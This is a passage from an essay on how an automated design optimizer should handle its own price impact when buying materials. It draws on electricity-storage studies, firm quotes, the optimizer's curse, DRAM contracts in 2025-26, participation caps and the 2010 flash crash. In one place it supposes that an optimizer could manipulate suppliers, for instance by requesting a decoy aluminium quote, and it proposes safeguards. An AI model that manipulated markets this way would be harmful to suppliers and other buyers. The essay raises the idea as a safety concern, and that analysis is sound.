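| Small (2 hours, 84.7 megawatts) | $24.2 million | $25.5 million |
| Large (10 hours, 847 megawatts) | $100.4 million | $36.0 million |

The price-taker model's earnings forecast was 5% too low for the small battery, because it ignored the benefit of clever bidding, and 178% too high for the large one, which had fifty times the storage. Price impact explains only part of the larger error. The model was also given every future price in advance and ignored limits on what the grid could absorb. On one January day it forecast earnings of $595,000, compared with $352,000 earned under the other model, which had failed to predict two price spikes.

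Even so, both models ranked no battery first, the small battery second and the large one a distant third, because batteries cost far more than they earned in this market. The price taker's revenue forecast was far off, but the error would not have changed the decision. It might have if batteries were cheaper, and it would also matter to anyone who had to raise money based on the forecast.

### What the price maker had to know

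The Brenner models assume that the user has perfect information about how the market clears.

| Information | Where it comes from | Does it concern people? |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout and line limits | Engineering data | No |
| Generators' capacities and costs | Plant data and fuel prices | Hardly |
| Rivals' offers | Assumed equal to their costs | In a real market, yes |
| Other users' demand | Hourly records | Only in aggregate |
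| Rules for setting prices | The operator's program | An institution, but a mechanical one |

Most of this is engineering data. In the 73-point study, a generator's cost is the price of its fuel multiplied by the amount it burns per unit of electricity. The institution that sets the electricity price does so by solving an optimization problem, which an optimizer can copy without knowing anything about the people who work there.

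A price maker can manage with much less than a full model of the market. In *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the cost function of the rest of the market, which a battery's owner cannot see, with a formula for how far the price moves when the battery trades. Deng and colleagues use a price forecast, one number for how demand responds, and six slopes for the supply curve, each covering a range of prices. Market records are enough to estimate the slopes.

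This is only partly reassuring for anyone who worries about optimizers that model people. The company in the two-zone example drove a price from $25 to zero using only the costs and capacities of three generators. An optimizer can therefore manipulate a market without modeling anyone's mind, and removing all its knowledge of people would not remove that ability.

The models also leave out any response from the generators, which keep offering power at cost while a customer takes millions of dollars from them. Real generators would probably change their offers, and a regulator might investigate. To keep its advantage, a company would then have to predict what the generators' managers and the regulator would do next, which it could not do from engineering data alone.

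### Goods bought by contract

Nobody seems to have run this comparison for an optimizer that designs products and buys materials, so applying the electricity results to copper is a matter of judgement. The general pattern should carry over, though the sizes are less certain. By not anticipating prices, a small buyer gives up little or nothing, while a dominant buyer gives up savings worth a few percent of its bill, much of which would have come at others' expense.

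One reason large users gain by anticipating prices is that everyone at the same place in the simulated markets pays the same price, so buying one more megawatt-hour can make all the others more expensive. A copper supplier, by contrast, can charge more for an extra ten tonnes without changing the price of the first hundred. Contracts like this weaken the incentive to buy less, and they would do the same in electricity. If the company in zone A had already bought its 400 MWh at $25, it would gain nothing by driving the price there to zero.

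The simulated grids also have to match supply and demand every hour with existing generators, whereas copper can be stored and mine owners can expand production with a few years' notice. This flexibility should make copper's price less sensitive to any one order, but it makes the market's response harder to calculate, because the response depends on what mine owners expect and whether they trust the buyer to return.

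A contract market also has no operator's market-clearing program that a buyer could copy to predict prices. Predicting a supplier's price requires knowledge of that particular firm, which is much closer to knowledge of people than knowledge of a transmission line's limit is. The electricity models also leave out negotiation, because a data centre cannot negotiate with a market-clearing program, so none of these studies estimates the value of negotiating.

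## Fixed price quotes

A copper supplier can promise its customers a price, unlike a program that clears an electricity market. Suppose a company's staff ask suppliers for prices, put them in a table and give the table to the optimizer. The optimizer finds the best design at those prices, and the company orders the copper the design needs. If the order pushes up the market price, the supplier bears the extra cost because it has already agreed to a price.

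This works only if the supplier cannot back out. A list price is what a seller asks today, and the seller can raise it when a large order arrives. A firm quote is a price that the seller must honour for a stated quantity until a stated time. A quote schedule is a table of firm quotes for several quantities of the same good.

### The copper order again

When the large copper buyer's optimizer trusted a list price of 100, the company ordered 300 units, paid 130 for each and gained nothing. If a dealer instead offers a firm quote of 100 with no limit on quantity, the company still orders 300 units but gains the 9,000 its optimizer predicted. The dealer has to buy the copper at 130 and loses 9,000. Dealers who want to avoid such losses therefore limit the quantity and quote a price that allows for the order's effect on the market.

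A dealer who has competitors and foresees the company's demand will quote 120. The company wants 200 units at that price, and the dealer must pay 120 per unit to get them. The company gains 4,000, the same as a price taker that re-optimizes until the price settles, but it needs only one search. The prices in the table stay fixed during that search, so it no longer matters whether r is below 1. A fixed quote also lets the small buyer that kept switching between copper and aluminium settle on aluminium.

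The large buyer can do better with a schedule.

| Units | Quoted price per unit | Value | Cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 105 | 7,750 | 5,250 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 110 | 15,000 | 11,000 | 4,000 |
| 150 | 115 | 21,750 | 17,250 | 4,500 |
| 200 | 120 | 28,000 | 24,000 | 4,000 |

The optimizer picks 150 units and gets the full 4,500 without modeling anyone's behavior. The table gives four points on the supply curve, all provided by the sellers.

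This optimizer accounts for the higher price of a larger order and buys less as a result, which makes it a price maker. But it takes the whole table of quotes as given, just as a price taker takes a single price as given. The sellers have fixed their reactions r in advance, so the price in the score V(x) − p(q(x), r) · q(x) depends only on the quantity. The optimizer can therefore exercise buyer power without needing to know anything about the sellers. The label "price taker" doesn't capture what matters for safety, which is whether the optimizer can change the table. It can't change the current one, though today's orders can influence the quotes in the next.

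The table doesn't have to be very detailed. If the best quantity falls halfway between two entries 50 units apart, the order is off by 25 units out of about 150, and the square rule gives a loss of less than 3%. Products with many materials need more quotes. Ten materials at five quantities each need 50 quotes if the prices are independent. If the price of each material depends on how much the company buys of the others, perhaps because they come from the same factory, the table needs a quote for each of nearly ten million combinations.

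Sellers may also refuse to offer such a schedule. If the supply curve reflects their costs, they earn 2,000 by selling 200 units at 120 but only 1,125 by selling 150 at 115. A seller with no competitors and a good idea of what copper is worth to the company would quote 136 for any quantity, and the company would buy 120 units and gain 1,440. Sellers can therefore still profit from modeling the buyer even when firm quotes remove the optimizer's reason to model them, and only competition protects the company from this.

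A quote for a whole package can leave both sides better off than a price per unit. If the sellers offer 200 units for a total of 23,250, the company gains 4,750 and the sellers earn 1,250, and both amounts are more than each side gets from the order for 150 units. The company no longer has a reason to order fewer units, because doing so does not make the rest cheaper.

### A promise to sell is an option

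A buyer with a firm quote can buy at the quoted price if the market price rises, or let the quote lapse and buy elsewhere if it falls. This right to buy without an obligation to do so is a call option, which traders normally pay for. *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* (Copeland and Galai, 1983) uses this idea to explain why securities dealers charge a spread between their buying and selling prices. A dealer who posts both prices is in effect giving options to anyone who knows more than they do. The spread should therefore be wider when prices are more volatile and narrower when the market is busier.

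A rough formula shows how much the copper seller is giving away. If daily price changes are independent and follow a bell curve, the right to buy a unit at today's price is worth about

0.4 × σ × √T,

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily price change and T is the number of days for which the quote is valid. Suppose that the price is 120 and σ is 1% of that, or 1.2.

| Quote valid for | Option value per unit | Option value on 200 units |
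|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 96 |
| 30 days | 2.6 | 526 |

Using the supply curve earned the large buyer 500 more than settled price taking did. If the seller charges the full value of the option, a month-long quote costs about as much as a market model would earn, while an hour-long quote costs almost nothing. A fast optimizer has an advantage because it needs the price held only while it searches. The option's value grows with the square root of the quote's duration, which also explains why sellers shorten their quotes in turbulent markets. If a seller cuts a quote from 30 days to one, daily price swings can grow to about five and a half times their size before the option is worth more than it was.

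The company can avoid the charge by giving up the option. If it promises to buy 200 units at 120 whatever happens to the market, the seller is as likely to gain from later price changes as to lose. But the company has to choose its design first, so it still needs an option during the search.

An option also brings back a small reason to forecast, because a buyer who can wait until the last hour to decide gains by knowing where the price is heading. The company can remove that reason by committing in advance to decide as soon as the search ends.

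Customers who forecast well raise the price for those who do not. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that even a dealer with no running costs and no profit needs a spread, because it must recover its losses to well-informed customers from everyone else. An optimizer without a market model is one of the customers who cover those losses. If the company could prove that its optimizer works from the table alone, sellers should be willing to quote it a better price. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, keeping the optimizer ignorant of the market could save the company money as well as improve safety.

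Asking for quotes also has a drawback. A company that asks six suppliers for 200 units of copper tells all six that it wants copper, which may move the price before it buys. Keim and Madhavan (1996), in *The Upstairs Market for Large-Block Transactions*, studied 5,625 large share trades that brokers had arranged privately. Prices had already moved before the day of the trade, and moved further for larger trades, as one would expect if news leaked out while the broker looked for someone to take the other side.

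If the optimizer requests quotes itself, it can affect prices by choosing what to ask for. For example, it could request a quote on a large amount of aluminium to worry copper suppliers into lowering their prices. Giving the optimizer a finished table of quotes prevents this.

### Thousands of prices, some of them wrong

A large price table will contain mistakes. Somebody types 105 instead of 150, or a supplier leaves last spring's price on its website. The optimizer tends to select designs that use prices that are too low, because these errors make the designs look cheaper than they are. The more prices it searches, the more likely it is that the winning design won because of an error.

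James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. It occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased, as long as they contain random error and someone picks the option that looks best. Their 2007 correction to the paper gives the size of the effect for a choice among three options when each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one is on average 0.85 worse than its estimate. If their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error), even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. With 30 equally good options the shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and with a thousand it is about 3.2.

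Suppose a thousand suppliers would all charge 120 for copper, but their list prices have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest list price will be about 110, so the optimizer will plan for a price of 110 when the company will actually pay 120.

If the 110 is a firm quote, the company pays 110 and the supplier takes the loss. But suppliers will resent a buyer whose optimizer reliably finds their worst mistakes, and they may dispute the quote, deliver late or add a margin next time. The score also depends on the design's predicted value, which no supplier guarantees. That value comes from a simulation with errors of its own, and the search favours those errors in the same way.

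The usual remedy is to trust an unusual price less the further it is from the others:

corrected price = average + w × (quoted price − average),

where w is the variance of the true prices divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true prices differ between suppliers with a standard deviation of 4, and the errors have one of 3, then w is 16/25, or 0.64. A quote of 110 against an average of 120 becomes 113.6. This is a simple case of the hierarchical Bayesian analysis that Smith and Winkler recommend. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after them, complains that hardly anyone has cited it.

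The company can estimate both variances by comparing old quotes with the invoices that followed, so the correction doesn't need a model of the suppliers as people. It starts to become such a model if the company estimates a separate error rate for each supplier and then asks why some of them misquote.

If all the quotes are equally unreliable, the correction changes the expected cost, and so the quantity and the comparison with other materials, but not which supplier looks cheapest. Suppose the table holds a thousand copper prices and only ten aluminium prices, all with random error with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest copper price will be too low by 3.2 standard deviations and the lowest aluminium price by 1.5, so copper gets an advantage of about 5 a unit only because more people sell it. Moving each price towards the average for its own material removes this advantage.

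### Baskets that the seller cannot see

Sellers can quote firm prices for large, awkward orders, even when they know little about what they are quoting for. The best evidence comes from share trading. *Packaging Liquidity* (Kavajecz and Keim, 2005) studied a fund manager who regularly had to buy and sell dozens or hundreds of different shares at once. The manager could trade them one by one and bear the price impact, or auction the whole list to brokers as a basket.

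By eight in the morning, the brokers in the auctions learned the number of shares, the total value, the mix of industries and similar summary figures, but not which companies were in the basket. By nine, each broker submitted a sealed bid with the commission it wanted for trading everything at the previous day's closing prices. The manager accepted the lowest bid or rejected them all by 9:15, before the market opened. Only a winning broker saw the list, so the losers could not use it to trade ahead of the winner.

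Over two years the manager auctioned 83 baskets worth $7.32 billion and accepted a bid for 48 of them. The winning bids averaged 0.67% of the basket's value. Kavajecz and Keim estimated from other institutions' trades that trading the shares individually would have cost 1.29%, so by that estimate the auctions cut the cost by 48%. The lowest bids for the other 35 baskets averaged 1.11%, but the manager rejected them and traded those baskets in the ordinary way at a higher average cost of 1.49%.

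The brokers could afford this mainly because some of their other customers wanted to sell what the manager wanted to buy, and a broker who matched the two didn't have to go to the market. Brokers could also take days or weeks over a difficult trade. This is close to an ideal version of the arrangement for a design optimizer, since the customer gets a firm price for a complicated order and only the sellers need to know the market.

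Quotes still became more expensive as the number of shares per company rose. The average trade was 15% of a normal day's trading in the baskets that the manager kept, compared with 11% in those that went to a broker. The brokers also protected themselves against the option they were giving. Most such arrangements excluded any share whose price had moved 5% overnight, so the quote lapsed when it would have been worth most.

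A company that buys copper to build cooling systems should not expect to save 48%. The manager's baskets were about half purchases and half sales, which makes matching easy, whereas the company only buys. The benchmark is also an estimate based on other investors' trades, and the data come from a single manager, who chose which baskets to keep.

### Memory chips in 2025 and 2026

The market for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, shows what happens to firm quotes when buyers become very large. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 87% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The buyers were companies run by people, so the case is a test of firm quotes but not evidence of how an optimizer would behave. Much of the evidence is trade reporting based on unnamed industry sources,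 because the contracts are confidential.

Before the shortage, buyers typically fixed a price for six to twelve months and renegotiated each quarter within about 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts as pricing power shifts back* (2026). This was close to the fixed table that a design optimizer needs, but it also gave buyers something close to a free option to purchase at the agreed price. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, later said that the old "long-term" agreements lasted only 12 months, could not force the customer to buy and were really handshake deals, according to Park Ji-eun of the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026).

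In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for its Stargate data centres. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025) put the requirement at up to 900,000 wafers a month by 2029 (wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips). That might be 40% of world DRAM output, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* (2025). An earlier story, Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025), quoted a South Korean presidential adviser who gave the figure as 900,000 wafers "in 2029". If he meant the total for the year, the requirement would be a twelfth as large.

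A buyer who sends a letter of intent reveals how much it wants before the sellers have promised a price, which is nearly the opposite of getting a firm quote. But OpenAI's letters did not cause the shortage by themselves. Some memory prices had been climbing since February, because manufacturers had moved production to the special memory used in AI chips and were giving up older types that customers still wanted. DRAM suppliers' stocks fell from at least 13 weeks' worth in late 2024 to between two and four weeks in October 2025. That month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much as it could deliver at any price, according to two people whom Reuters interviewed.

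Firm prices then became scarce. A component trader in Shenzhen told Reuters that distributors' quotes, which used to last a month, now expired daily and sometimes hourly. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Reportedly Shift to Short-Term, Post-Settlement Deals* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the three big manufacturers were replacing fixed prices with settlement after delivery for some large American customers. Under these terms, if a customer signs at 100 won and the market price doubles by the end of the contract, the customer owes another 100 won. An optimizer that used the signing price would have chosen its design based on half the final price. Many contracts also shortened to three months or even one month.

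Firm quotes largely disappeared because of buyers' combined demand and because prices moved so fast that holding a quote for a month had become expensive for sellers. The size of each buyer was not the reason, as small firms did worse than large ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI memory crunch forces DRAM market into 'hourly pricing' model, report claims* (2026) describes about 100 favoured customers who got their chips first, and more than 190,000 smaller companies competing for the rest, with quotes that could rise within minutes.

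The shortage also made quantity as uncertain as price. Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers, according to TrendForce's *Volume-Locked, Price-Flexible LTAs Gain Ground in DRAM* (2026). Kioxia, a Japanese maker of storage chips, said it sometimes favoured long-standing partners over customers who offered more money. Chinese technology companies sent executives to lobby Samsung and SK Hynix for supplies. If a seller allocates goods based on its judgment of each customer, the optimizer can no longer tell from a price table what it can buy, and understanding the seller becomes valuable again.

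### What the five-year agreements fix

In response, contracts became longer and stricter from mid-2026. Micron announced 16 agreements in June, most of them running to 2030, that require customers to pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had put up $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, and S&P Global (2026) put the minimum enforceable revenue at $100 billion. Samsung signed five-year agreements with five large data-centre customers (Wang, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*, 2026). By October, manufacturers had committed up to 70% of their capacity to long-term agreements (Han, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, 2026).

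These contracts take away the buyer's free option to walk away when the price falls, and in return sellers are willing to make promises that last for years.

Most of the promises cover quantity, and few fix a price. Micron said on its June 2026 earnings call that its largest agreements have a price ceiling and a floor, with the ceiling for existing products set at that quarter's market price. A modest share of the revenue comes from contracts with a fixed price or with no price limits. Between the ceiling and the floor, the price follows the market every quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026). Elsewhere, manufacturers and customers renegotiate prices every year or half-year, according to Park's comparison of the three makers' contracts (2026). Some contracts have a floor but no ceiling, according to the Chinese site Wallstreetcn's account of a Goldman Sachs report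 (2026), and these don't protect the buyer against rising prices.

A price ceiling and floor can still be enough for a design optimizer. The company can run the search once at each price, and if the same design is best both times, nobody has to forecast the price. For the small copper buyer with the aluminium alternative, copper is the better choice whenever it costs less than about 101.7. The optimizer should therefore choose copper if the contract keeps the copper price between 95 and 101, and aluminium if the contract keeps it between 103 and 110. The company has a reason to predict the market only if the range includes 101.7, and even then it could use the ceiling and accept that it will sometimes pick the second-best design.

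The obligation to pay also affects the design. Once the company owes money for 150 units of copper whatever it does, using fewer saves nothing unless it can resell the rest. A correct price table would list those 150 units at their resale value, which may be close to zero, and the optimizer would then use copper where it would not otherwise be worth using. It might choose a worse design that uses all 150 units over a better one that needs only 100. The company also has to guess in 2026 how much copper it will need in 2030. Fixed quotes reduce its need to predict its suppliers but make mistakes about its own future needs more expensive.

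In late 2026 the market was calmer but far from normal. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reported that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier on only about 4% more shipments. Average revenue per unit was therefore about four and a half times as high. In November the research firm TrendForce forecast that general-purpose DRAM prices would rise another 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and at most 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). By 1 December, price ceilings in long-term agreements covered nearly half of the volume customers were buying, which TrendForce gave as one reason for the slowdown.

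Supply is harder to judge because forecasts conflict. Han, in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026), reported in October that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expected shipments to grow. Both could be right if customers with long agreements are getting more and everyone else much less. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly asking Samsung for ten-year contracts (Shaik, *Chinese tech giants seek 10-year memory chip contracts with Samsung*, 2026).

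Because prices have kept rising since June, customers whose ceiling is the June market price are presumably paying that ceiling now. Their price is fixed for the moment, and nothing they do in the market can raise it. They therefore have no reason to limit their orders, and they don't seem to be doing so. After signing their long agreements, the American cloud companies ordered additional server memory, and Evertiq reports that these extra orders were the main cause of the rise in contract prices in the third quarter. The ceilings kept the price of the contracted volumes from rising, so the increase applied to the extra orders and to buyers who had no ceiling. If the market price drops back below the ceilings, the quarterly adjustments will tie the contract prices to it again, and each of these companies will have a reason to care how its orders affect the price of everything it has agreed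 to buy.

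## Scale caps and participation-rate limits

A company that can't get firm quotes can still limit how much it buys. Investment firms face a similar problem when they must trade more shares than a market can easily absorb, and they have automated how they handle it.

### Trading at a fixed share of the market

Suppose a fund has to buy 100,000 shares of a company without pushing the price up much. It can use a participation-rate algorithm, a program that keeps the fund's trading to a set percentage of all trading in the stock, such as 10%. Each minute the program orders a tenth of the number of shares traded in the previous minute, so it orders 2,000 shares if 20,000 were traded and 500 if 5,000 were. It stops when it has bought all 100,000, which takes about an hour and forty minutes if the market trades 10,000 shares a minute.

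Programs differ in which trades they count. The broker Instinet, for example, leaves some trades made away from public exchanges out of the participation rate and tracks them separately. Percentages vary too. Kyle and Obizhaeva write in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (2023) that traders often spread large orders over several days to keep them below 5 or 10% of average daily volume.

The equivalent for a design optimizer is a scale cap, a limit on the share of a material's output that its designs may use over a period. Suppose producers will make a million tonnes of a copper alloy next year and the company sets a cap of 1%, or 10,000 tonnes. If it plans to build 50,000 cooling systems, each can contain at most 200 kilograms of the alloy. The optimizer then maximizes

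V(x) − p · q(x), subject to q(x) ≤ C,

where p is still a fixed number from the table and C is the cap. The search simply rejects any design that needs more.

The fund still buys all 100,000 shares under a participation limit, only more slowly, whereas a scale cap leaves the company with less copper, so it has to use thinner plates, choose another metal or build fewer systems. The company gives up more, but evidence on price impact suggests that buying slowly helps less than one might expect.

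### The square-root law

In securities markets, the impact of a large order follows a fairly regular pattern called the square-root law:

impact ≈ σ × √(Q/V).

Q is the size of the whole order, V is the amount the market trades in a day, and σ is the daily volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the daily price change. (The full formula also has a constant, usually close to 1.) If volatility is 2%, the law gives these figures:

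| Order as a share of daily volume | Average price impact |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

Making an order 100 times smaller makes its price impact only 10 times smaller, so no sharp threshold separates price makers from price takers. A company that tightens its cap from 10% of daily volume to 1% still has about a third of the impact it had before.

*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) is the most complete test, using records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Sato and Kanazawa treated a run of purchases or sales by one trader as a single large order, and measured how impact grew with order size in 2,299 datasets, each covering one stock over about four years. The exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line, averaged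 0.489. It varied little between stocks, and a simulation in which every stock followed the square root exactly produced almost as much variation by chance. They expect a straight line for very small orders, which would make impact shrink faster with order size there than the square root predicts.

The law contains no term for time, and *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses the same Tokyo data, notes that impact does not depend on how long the order takes to complete. If so, a company can reduce its impact only by buying less in total, not by buying more slowly. Kyle and Obizhaeva partly disagree, because they think unusually fast trading adds a temporary price movement. A company could avoid this movement by spreading its copper purchases over a year, but a monthly limit that leaves the yearly total unchanged may do little else.

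Small buyers lose more by ignoring price impact when it follows a square-root curve than in the earlier straight-line example. Suppose an order of 300 units still raises the price of copper from 100 to 130, but along a square-root curve. The small buyer's 30 units then cost about 109.5 each instead of 103, and by trusting the old price it loses about 7% of its best possible gain instead of 1%. In general, the percentage a small buyer loses shrinks in proportion to its size, rather than to the square of its size as with a straight line.

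Copper may not follow this law. The measurements come from exchanges where thousands of anonymous traders deal every day, while a manufacturer may buy from six firms under yearly contracts. Trading volume also differs from output, because traders can buy and sell the same tonne many times before anyone uses it. The formula therefore can't convert a 1% share of output into a price change, but it is a good reason to doubt that a small share has no effect.

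### Where to set the cap

In the running example, the large buyer's optimizer uses the old price of 100 and would order 300 units without a cap. With a cap below 300, it orders the full capped amount, so the buyer gains what the same quantities earned under the quote schedule. The gain is 2,500 with a cap of 50 units, 4,000 with 100 and 4,500 with 150. With a cap of 200, it falls back to 4,000.

A cap of 150 units gives the company everything it could have gained by using the supply curve, without putting the curve in the optimizer. An optimizer that used the curve would also order the full amount under a cap of 50, 100 or 150, so at or below 150 units the curve wouldn't change how much to buy. The cap doesn't have to be so tight that the price barely moves. That would be very expensive here, because keeping the price rise to 1% would take a cap of 10 units and reduce the gain to only 580.

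The cap leaves some uses for a market model. Persuading the suppliers to give a discount of 5 a unit would still earn 250 under a cap of 50 and 750 under a cap of 150. The optimizer's forecasts can also be wrong. With a cap of 150 and a listed price of 100, it predicts a gain of 6,750 from copper and would reject an aluminium design worth 5,000, although copper will earn only 4,500. The company can correct this by listing 115, the price it expects to pay at the cap.

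However, setting the cap at 150 requires knowledge of both the market and the company's needs, and the cap has to be kept up to date. If each unit of copper became worth 30 less to the company, the optimizer would order 150 units even without the cap, so the cap would have no effect and the company's gain would be zero. The best order would then be 75 units.

A company's past orders are a poor guide to how much its buying moves the price unless there are a great many of them. By the square-root law, an order for 1% of daily volume moves the price by 0.2% on average, while the price moves by about 2% a day for other reasons. If each order takes a day, the company would need about 900 orders to measure the effect to within a third of its size. Few companies buy copper that many times, so the person who sets the cap will probably need other firms' data or long experience of the trade.

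The estimate will be rough, so the direction of its error matters. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) studied about 190,000 futures orders that an investment firm placed between 2012 and 2022, ranging from 0.01% to 10% of daily volume. Impact grew with order size to the power 0.48, again close to a square root. The paper also calculates what a trader loses by using the wrong model. A trader who assumes that impact grows in proportion to order size overestimates the cost of large orders and trades too little, which shrinks profits but rarely turns them into losses. One who overestimates how quickly impact levels off trades too much, and can lose money even when the price forecast is right.

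With an exponent of exactly one half, one of their formulas implies that an order s times the most profitable size earns 3s − 2s^1.5 times the maximum profit. In the copper example, where the supply curve is a straight line, the order earns 2s − s² times the maximum.

| Order compared with the best size | Share of best profit, square root | Share of best profit, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 50% | 44% |
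| Half | 79% | 75% |
| Twice | 34% | 0% |
| Three times | −139% | −300% |

So a company that is unsure of the best size should set its cap below its best guess. At half the best size, it still keeps at least three quarters of the gain. Hey and colleagues similarly advise traders to choose the more cautious end of the range of plausible estimates. They also found that a good statistical fit does little to protect against losses. A tenfold error in the estimate of how quickly impact fades worsened the fit by less than 2%, but an error in that estimate can make a profitable strategy lose money.

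With a cap of 50, the large buyer earns 2,000 less than a competitor that models the market freely, and with a cap of 100 it earns 500 less.

### A cap in American securities law

A company that buys back its own shares can drive up the price and mislead investors about what the shares are worth. In 1982 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 10b-18, which tells companies how to avoid this. A company that follows it is safe from a charge of manipulation based only on the manner, timing, price or volume of its purchases.

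The volume limit is 25% of average daily trading over the previous four weeks. The company may not pay more than the higher of the best independent bid and the last independent trade price, where "independent" excludes its own bids and purchases. It must also use a single broker each day and not buy at the opening or near the close. The rule is voluntary, but breaking any one condition removes the protection from all of that day's purchases.

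The SEC (2003) revised the rule and explained that the volume limit stops a company from dominating the market in its shares and the price limit stops it from leading the price. The SEC's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 10b-18* (2017) give an example in which the highest independent bid is $10.10, the last independent trade was at $10.15 and sellers are asking $10.20. The company may pay up to $10.15. If someone else then trades at $10.12, the company's limit falls to that price.

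At 2% volatility, the square-root law gives a price impact of about 1% for an order equal to 25% of daily volume. That is too much for the company to count as a price taker, so a cap meant to prevent manipulation can be far looser than one meant to keep the price nearly fixed.

A design optimizer could use the price limit too. The company would update its price table only from sales in which it took no part, and would stop buying if its suppliers asked for more than the latest such price. That price would still not be completely independent of the company, whose own large purchases may have raised what other buyers pay. The limit also depends on knowing what others paid, which is easy on an exchange but hard where contracts are confidential.

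Some of the 2003 changes are useful precedents. Until then, the 25% limit ignored large block purchases, so a company could buy much more than the limit seemed to allow. The SEC began counting blocks, except for one a week. It also tightened the cap for companies that have announced a merger, because they may have more to gain from a high share price. In most such cases the cap is now 25% of trading or the company's average daily buybacks over the previous three months, whichever is lower. A company that owned a large stockpile of copper would similarly profit from a rise in the copper price, so its optimizer might need a tighter cap.

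### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Rule 10b-18 calculates its cap from four weeks of trading, but an American mutual fund company used a much shorter period in 2010. The company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect its investments against a fall in share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

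*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length a report on what happened next by staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. The algorithm started at 2:32 p.m., on a day when fears about European debt had already unsettled the market. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts at first. But these firms do not keep large holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders resold what they bought, often to one another, so volume rose even though few lasting buyers had appeared. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the algorithm responded to the higher volume by selling more.

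By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price had dropped more than 5% in five minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover. Some individual shares were still falling. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) mentions that Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes.

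Such a cap can fail because the algorithm's own sales add to the trading volume that sets its limit. Suppose that each contract the algorithm sells leads to k contracts of trading in total, as intermediaries pass it around. At a participation rate of 9%, the algorithm responds by selling another 0.09k contracts. If k is greater than about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the algorithm keeps speeding up because of its own trading. At a rate of 1%, k would have to exceed 100 for this to happen. This example illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of what happened that afternoon.

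How far the order caused the crash is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange and so had an interest in the answer, objected the day after the staff report came out that the order was only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of the selling happened while the price was rising. According to ai-CIO, the market data firm Nanex reached a similar view after the seller gave it the trading records, and called the algorithm "very well behaved". The staff's own figures also imply that about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45, so the dispute is more about the effect of selling the first 35,000 than about the facts.

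In 2015 US officials blamed the crash on Navinder Sarao, a British trader who they alleged had placed large sell orders with no intention of carrying them out (Fortune, 2016). Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash. The data fitted the staff's explanation that a large and badly executed order hit a market already under stress. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in *The Flash Crash* that the firms that normally keep prices in line across markets had stopped doing so, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market.

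The fall was larger than the order's size alone would explain. Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that a square-root model predicts a drop of 0.13% and their own model predicts 0.61%, but the actual drop was 5.12%. They suspect that speed caused much of the difference. The algorithm finished in about 20 minutes, while two orders of similar size in earlier months had taken five and six hours.

Even if the order was only a minor cause, the 9% limit failed to match the selling to what the market could absorb. It was tied to trading volume, which was rising while willing buyers disappeared. A cap for a design optimizer should therefore depend on something that a burst of trading cannot inflate, such as the tonnes of copper that producers expect to refine over a year. Buying should also stop at a set price until a person has looked at why the price reached that level.

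### What the cap should count

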